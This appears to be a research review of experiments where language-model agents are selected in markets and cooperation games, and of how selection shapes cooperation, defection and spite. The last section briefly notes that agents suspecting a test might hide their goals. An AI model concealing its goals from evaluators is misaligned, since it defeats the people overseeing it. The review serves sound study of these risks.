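*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* measures this bias by adding a condition without selection. Twenty agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 with different prompts, answered one arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. Each started with 1,000 units of money and received 100 for any answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer. The other had no fine for mistakes but charged 1 for every token, the small unit of text in which models write. When an agent went bankrupt, Claude created a replacement by rewriting the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents.

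In the neutral condition there was no money. Two randomly chosen agents disappeared in each round, and Claude rewrote the prompts of randomly chosen agents to replace them. The averages over ten runs per condition were:

| | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for mistakes | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
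| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Selection may not explain the whole rise in accuracy from 37 to 94 per cent, because accuracy also rose to 67 per cent in the neutral condition, where nothing favoured it. That smaller rise was not statistically significant with ten runs, but it suggests that rewriting tends to produce more elaborate prompts, which lead to more careful work. The neutral condition probably overstates the effect of rewriting in the market with fines, since it replaced two agents per round and that market replaced only 0.74 on average.

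The evidence of selection is clearer in the market that charged for tokens, because accuracy fell there even though rewriting seemed to raise it. An agent that used 309 tokens lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round. In eight of the ten runs, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral condition. The surviving prompts included instructions such as "You are a silent calculator".

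The agents had no information about how the market worked, no feedback and no memory. The model that rewrote their prompts had no information about the rules either. This matters because a model that has the rules can work out a better strategy from them, and the population then improves even if selection has no effect. Vallinder and Hughes had given their agents the rules and shown new agents the survivors' scores.

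Accuracy collapsed even though agents were not charged for being accurate, because selection favoured agents that wrote less, and those agents also made more mistakes. Selection could remove concern for others in the same way if that concern tended to accompany a habit that agents were charged for. However, the agents in this market never dealt with one another, so the experiment cannot show whether selection would favour negotiation or zero-sum competition.

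### Repeated matches between pairs

*Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) introduced a design in which agents interact. Models are instructed to be aggressive, cooperative or neutral, and write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Selection then acts on these three attitudes.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment in May with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote 25 strategies for each attitude under each of three prompt styles. Pairs of strategies played 1,000 rounds with the payoffs used earlier. Populations of 12 agents then went through a Moran process, in which agents with higher payoffs are more likely to reproduce, each copy replaces another agent, and the process continues until only one attitude is left. Each condition had 500 runs.

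When the three attitudes started with four agents each, the aggressive one took over in 2 to 27 per cent of runs, depending on the model and prompt, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. The cooperative attitude won most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt, and the neutral attitude in the other two. With the default prompt, it matters little whether the cooperative or neutral attitude won, because their strategies nearly always cooperated with each other.

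If only chance were at work, eight aggressive agents out of 12 would take over in 67 per cent of runs. They took over in only 12 per cent with Claude's default strategies, but in 65 per cent with those that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote when the prompt described the game as a real-world situation. The average payoffs per round explain the difference. A single cooperative Claude agent among 11 aggressive ones would earn 1.89 and the others about 1.08, because it gets even aggressive strategies to cooperate some of the time. A cooperative Gemini agent in the same position would earn 0.99 and the aggressive ones about 1.34.

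Mistakes helped the aggressive attitude, as one would expect from the theory of reciprocity. When each move had a 10 per cent chance of being reversed, the aggressive majority took over in 52 to 77 per cent of runs.

Rewriting caused no drift here, because no new strategies appeared during the evolution. But the models' trained habits determined which strategies selection could act on. Their training data includes a great deal about the prisoner's dilemma, so they may have been repeating textbook solutions. When the prompt disguised the game, for instance as a trade negotiation, aggressive agents became the majority more often with all four models. The rate rose from 12 to 32 per cent with Claude and from 24 to 65 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

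Asking Claude to criticise and improve its own strategies had an even larger effect, raising the rate from 12 to 59 per cent. The improved aggressive strategies did not fight constantly, even when they won. They earned 2.4 against each other instead of 1, so cooperators lost most of their advantage.

### Groups of four and groups of sixty-four

Willis and colleagues' study of hundreds of agents, published in February, had a much gloomier result. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 "collective" and 512 "selfish" strategies for each of three games. In one game, agents could pay into a pool that was then doubled and shared equally. In another, every agent benefited if at least half contributed. In the third, agents harvested a resource that could run out.

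A population of 512 users played in random groups of four or 64 for 20 rounds. Users then compared results and sometimes copied a more successful user's model and attitude. Willis and colleagues ran this process 100 times for each game and group size, with 2,000 generations in each run. The table shows averages over the last 100 generations. Welfare is scaled from 0 for the worst possible total to 100 for the best.

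| | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared pool | 40% | 11% | 65 | 4 |
| Contribution threshold | 18% | 9% | 57 | 23 |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91 | 15 |

Mutation in this model was equally likely to produce either attitude, so without selection about half of the users would be collective. By that standard, selection worked against the collective attitude even in groups of four, except in the resource game.

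In Willis and colleagues' experiments, selection depended more on which model users chose than on whether their strategies were collective or selfish. Gemini's collective and selfish strategies together made up 84 per cent of the population, in nearly equal numbers, because even its selfish strategies preserved the resource in small groups. When they made selection stronger, the share of collective users fell, but welfare rose because more users switched to Gemini.

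In the pool game, larger groups make contributing less worthwhile. An agent that contributes 1 gets 0.5 back in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Willis and colleagues also suggest that some small groups, by luck, consist entirely of collective agents, and that their success encourages others to copy them. But when each agent played 16 games per generation instead of four, which should average out most of this luck, the results hardly changed. Group size may also matter because many strategies respond to how many others cooperated, and one agent influences that number far more in a group of four.

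Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open why the two studies disagree, but mentions population size and the selection rule as possible reasons. Population size is an unlikely explanation, because selection on relative success favours harming rivals more in a population of 12 than in one of 512. Differences between the games matter more. Agents in the group games saw only how many others had cooperated, so they could not retaliate against a particular defector, as agents playing in pairs could. The group games also lasted 20 rounds instead of 1,000, and the selfish strategies nearly always defected in the last round.

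### Cooperation that nothing selected

How a fixed model behaves can differ greatly from what selection would favour. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five models play 10,000 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas in total against copies of themselves. They multiplied all the payoffs by a number between 0.01 and 1,000, which changes only the units and so should not affect an agent that only maximises its payoff. But Grok 4.20's cooperation rate ranged from 27 to 91 per cent depending on the multiplier, and the other four models' rates changed too, often in different directions.

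Han and colleagues compared this with a calculation in which agents copy one another's rules: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, or repeat a move after a good result and change it after a bad one. Larger payoffs strengthen selection because they make an agent more likely to copy whoever is doing better. As the payoff multiplier rose from 0.25 to 1,000, the share of agents that always defect rose from 45 per cent to almost 100. Over the same range, only 26 to 31 per cent of the language models' games resembled the always-defect rule.

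A survey of these models would therefore suggest that high stakes are fairly safe, but selection among the four rules leads to defection. No model in the experiment gained or lost copies, so the comparison does not show that the theory is wrong or that the models would keep cooperating if selection began.

All five models also reciprocated poorly, tending to repeat their own last move more than they responded to their partner's. At every multiplier, Qwen3 and Grok cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish than when it called them cooperative. Researchers who select among agents labelled "selfish" and "cooperative" therefore have to check how the agents actually behave. Willis and colleagues did so, and found that each model's collective strategies cooperated more overall than its selfish ones.

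*Cooperation Without Adaptation*, published in October, examined trained habits more directly. Six players started with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player could contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a common pool. If the final total was below 120 units, a catastrophe destroyed everyone's remaining units with a known probability. The study used five models and 3,950 games.

When the probability of catastrophe was zero, contributing helped nobody. Four of the five models contributed anyway, averaging between 18 and 37 units per player, while GPT-5.6 Luna contributed nothing. When the prompt stated that only the player's own payoff mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5's contribution fell from 20.9 units to 0.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's from 20 to 1.4. But at every positive risk, both still contributed about 20 units, an equal share of the target. Both could usually identify which of two plans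 would earn more at a given risk, but this did not change how they played.

### Selection among habits

The same study used the measured payoffs to calculate which model would take over if agents copied whoever earned more. In a population of six, where everyone plays in the same group, that model was Qwen3-235B. It usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, whether or not the group still needed its contribution.

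Suppose five Gemini agents contribute 20 each and one Qwen agent contributes 18. The pool reaches 118, which is 2 short of the target. If the probability of catastrophe is 90 per cent, each Gemini agent can expect to keep 2 units and the Qwen agent 2.2. If the Qwen agent had contributed once more, all six would have kept 20. Qwen's expected payoff is still higher than the others', so its share grows.

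In a larger population, some groups have no Qwen agent and do well. If there is one Qwen agent among seven, each Gemini agent is in a group without it one time in six and would earn about 5 units on average, while the Qwen agent would still earn 2.2. With 30 agents, a Gemini agent would average about 17. This simplified example assumes that a group with a Qwen agent always fails, although such groups reached the target in 11 of 30 actual games. It still shows why the winner changed to Gemini at seven or eight agents when the risk was moderate or high. At low risk, Qwen won in populations of both sizes.

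This fits the theory of selection on relative success. No agent had to intend harm, because Qwen's habit of stopping in the last round had the same effect as spite. At a 90 per cent risk, groups reached the target 47 per cent of the time after selection in the population of six, compared with 76 per cent when models were chosen at random.

The study also cites work by Luis Celiktemel and colleagues, in which prompts evolved to defect under selection between individuals but stayed helpful under selection between groups. For AI systems, the level at which selection acts depends partly on whether customers compare single assistants or whole teams.

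### Attack and trade under scarcity

Most of these games offer only a choice between helping and not helping. Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, let agents attack and trade. Sixteen agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved around a grid, gathered food and tokens, and died if they ran out of food. Pasichnyk varied how much food each agent used per turn and kept the supply constant. There were two runs at the lowest level and one at each of the others:

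| Food used per turn | Trades | Attacks | Survivors | Turns played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 and 12 | 76 and 85 | 3 and 4 | 60 |
| 4 | 12 | 63 | 2 | 60 |
| 5 | 29 | 61 | 2 | 60 |
| 6 | 16 | 39 | 1 | 58 |
| 7 | 8 | 19 | 1 | 20 |

Pasichnyk concludes that moderate scarcity encourages cooperation the most, by analogy with a psychological law that people perform best under moderate stress. But the total numbers of trades and attacks fall at the highest levels of scarcity partly because dead agents do neither, and the peak of 29 trades in a single run could be chance. Trades made up a larger share of all actions under extreme scarcity (about 4 per cent) than when food was plentiful (a little under 2 per cent), while attacks made up a smaller share (about 9 per cent, compared with about 12). Attacks outnumbered trades in every run.

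In another run, food was easy to get and agents competed for partners to reproduce with. They traded 6 times, tried to reproduce 17 times and never attacked. Easy survival alone cannot explain the lack of attacks, since agents that used the same amount of food in the other experiment attacked 76 and 85 times. But this run also used a smaller grid, fewer turns and a newer version of the game, which let agents send messages.

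These experiments show how one model reacts to pressure, but they provide very little evidence about selection. Agents died, but strategies did not pass to later games. The three offspring born in the last run inherited traits such as strength and speed, but the same language model made all the decisions.

### Group size, repetition and visibility

The evidence fits the theory best on the effect of repetition. Populations playing long matches in pairs mostly ended up cooperating, though errors made this less likely. Long matches alone were not enough, because some models' cooperative strategies did badly against aggressive ones.

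"Group size" can mean the number of players in each game or the number of agents in the whole population, and the two have opposite effects. With more players in each game, a contribution returns less to its giver and retaliation is harder to target, so selection favours selfishness, as in the groups of 64. In a larger population, harming a rival brings less advantage, so selection can favour the model that contributes its share, as in the collective-risk game. Results for a few sizes may not extend to others. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) found that interaction can strengthen individual models' biases or even reverse their preferences, and that these effects change nonlinearly as groups grow.

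Which agents meet each other also matters. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, 50 GPT-4o agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma on different networks while their prompts evolved over 100 generations. Cooperation lasted on every network, but its stability depended heavily on the network's structure. The theory of relatedness would predict some such effect if copies tend to end up next to each other.

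There is much less evidence on visibility. When Vallinder and Hughes showed donors only the recipient's last donation, without the behaviour of earlier partners, cooperation increased less among Claude agents. This result concerns the visibility of past behaviour, whereas the theory of spite and altruism concerns visible preferences. In none of these populations could agents see one another's goals while selection acted on those goals. Experiments in which models exchange programs come closer to testing the theory, but a program shows what an agent will do in one game and need not reveal its goals.

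### What a test of final goals would need

None of these experiments selected agents by their final goals over a long period. Vallinder and Hughes gave every agent the same goal, to end up with as many units as possible. Willis and colleagues let attitudes compete for 2,000 generations, but each attitude was an instruction for writing a fixed program with no goals beyond the game. The prompts in the simulated market changed how agents did arithmetic rather than their goals.

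A suitable experiment would start with agents that really have different goals, probably instilled by training and not just by a line in a prompt. Researchers would have to check that each goal also guides behaviour in situations unlike the competition. Some goals should differ only in content, such as making paperclips or staplers. If agents with one of these goals consistently beat agents with the other, the likely cause would be a habit from training. Other goals should differ in ways that matter according to the theory, such as whether an agent can postpone them, or whether it wants copies of itself or wants something that others could provide equally well.

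Agents would also need a way to spend resources on their goals, both during and after the competition. Because patient agents with different goals may behave identically while they compete, researchers would have to end the competition and observe how the survivors use what they have gained. Agents that suspected a test might still hide their goals, so researchers would also have to examine the models internally.

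Agents should also help design their successors over many generations, a step at which goals can disappear. A control population would go through the same number of redesigns, but with survivors chosen at random. Comparing the two populations would separate the effects of selection from those of drift. Starting several populations from different base models would show how much the results depend on habits learned in training. In some runs, agents should not know what determines survival.

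To test whether the survivors negotiate, an experiment would need to let agents make binding agreements and also let them fight in ways that destroy part of the prize. Researchers could then vary one condition at a time: the number of competitors, the chance of meeting again or the visibility of goals. A ten-generation run of the donor game with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about $10, so a thousand generations of prompts would cost about $1,000 at that price. Training new models in every generation would be far more expensive, which may be why experiments so far have let prompts and strategies evolve instead.
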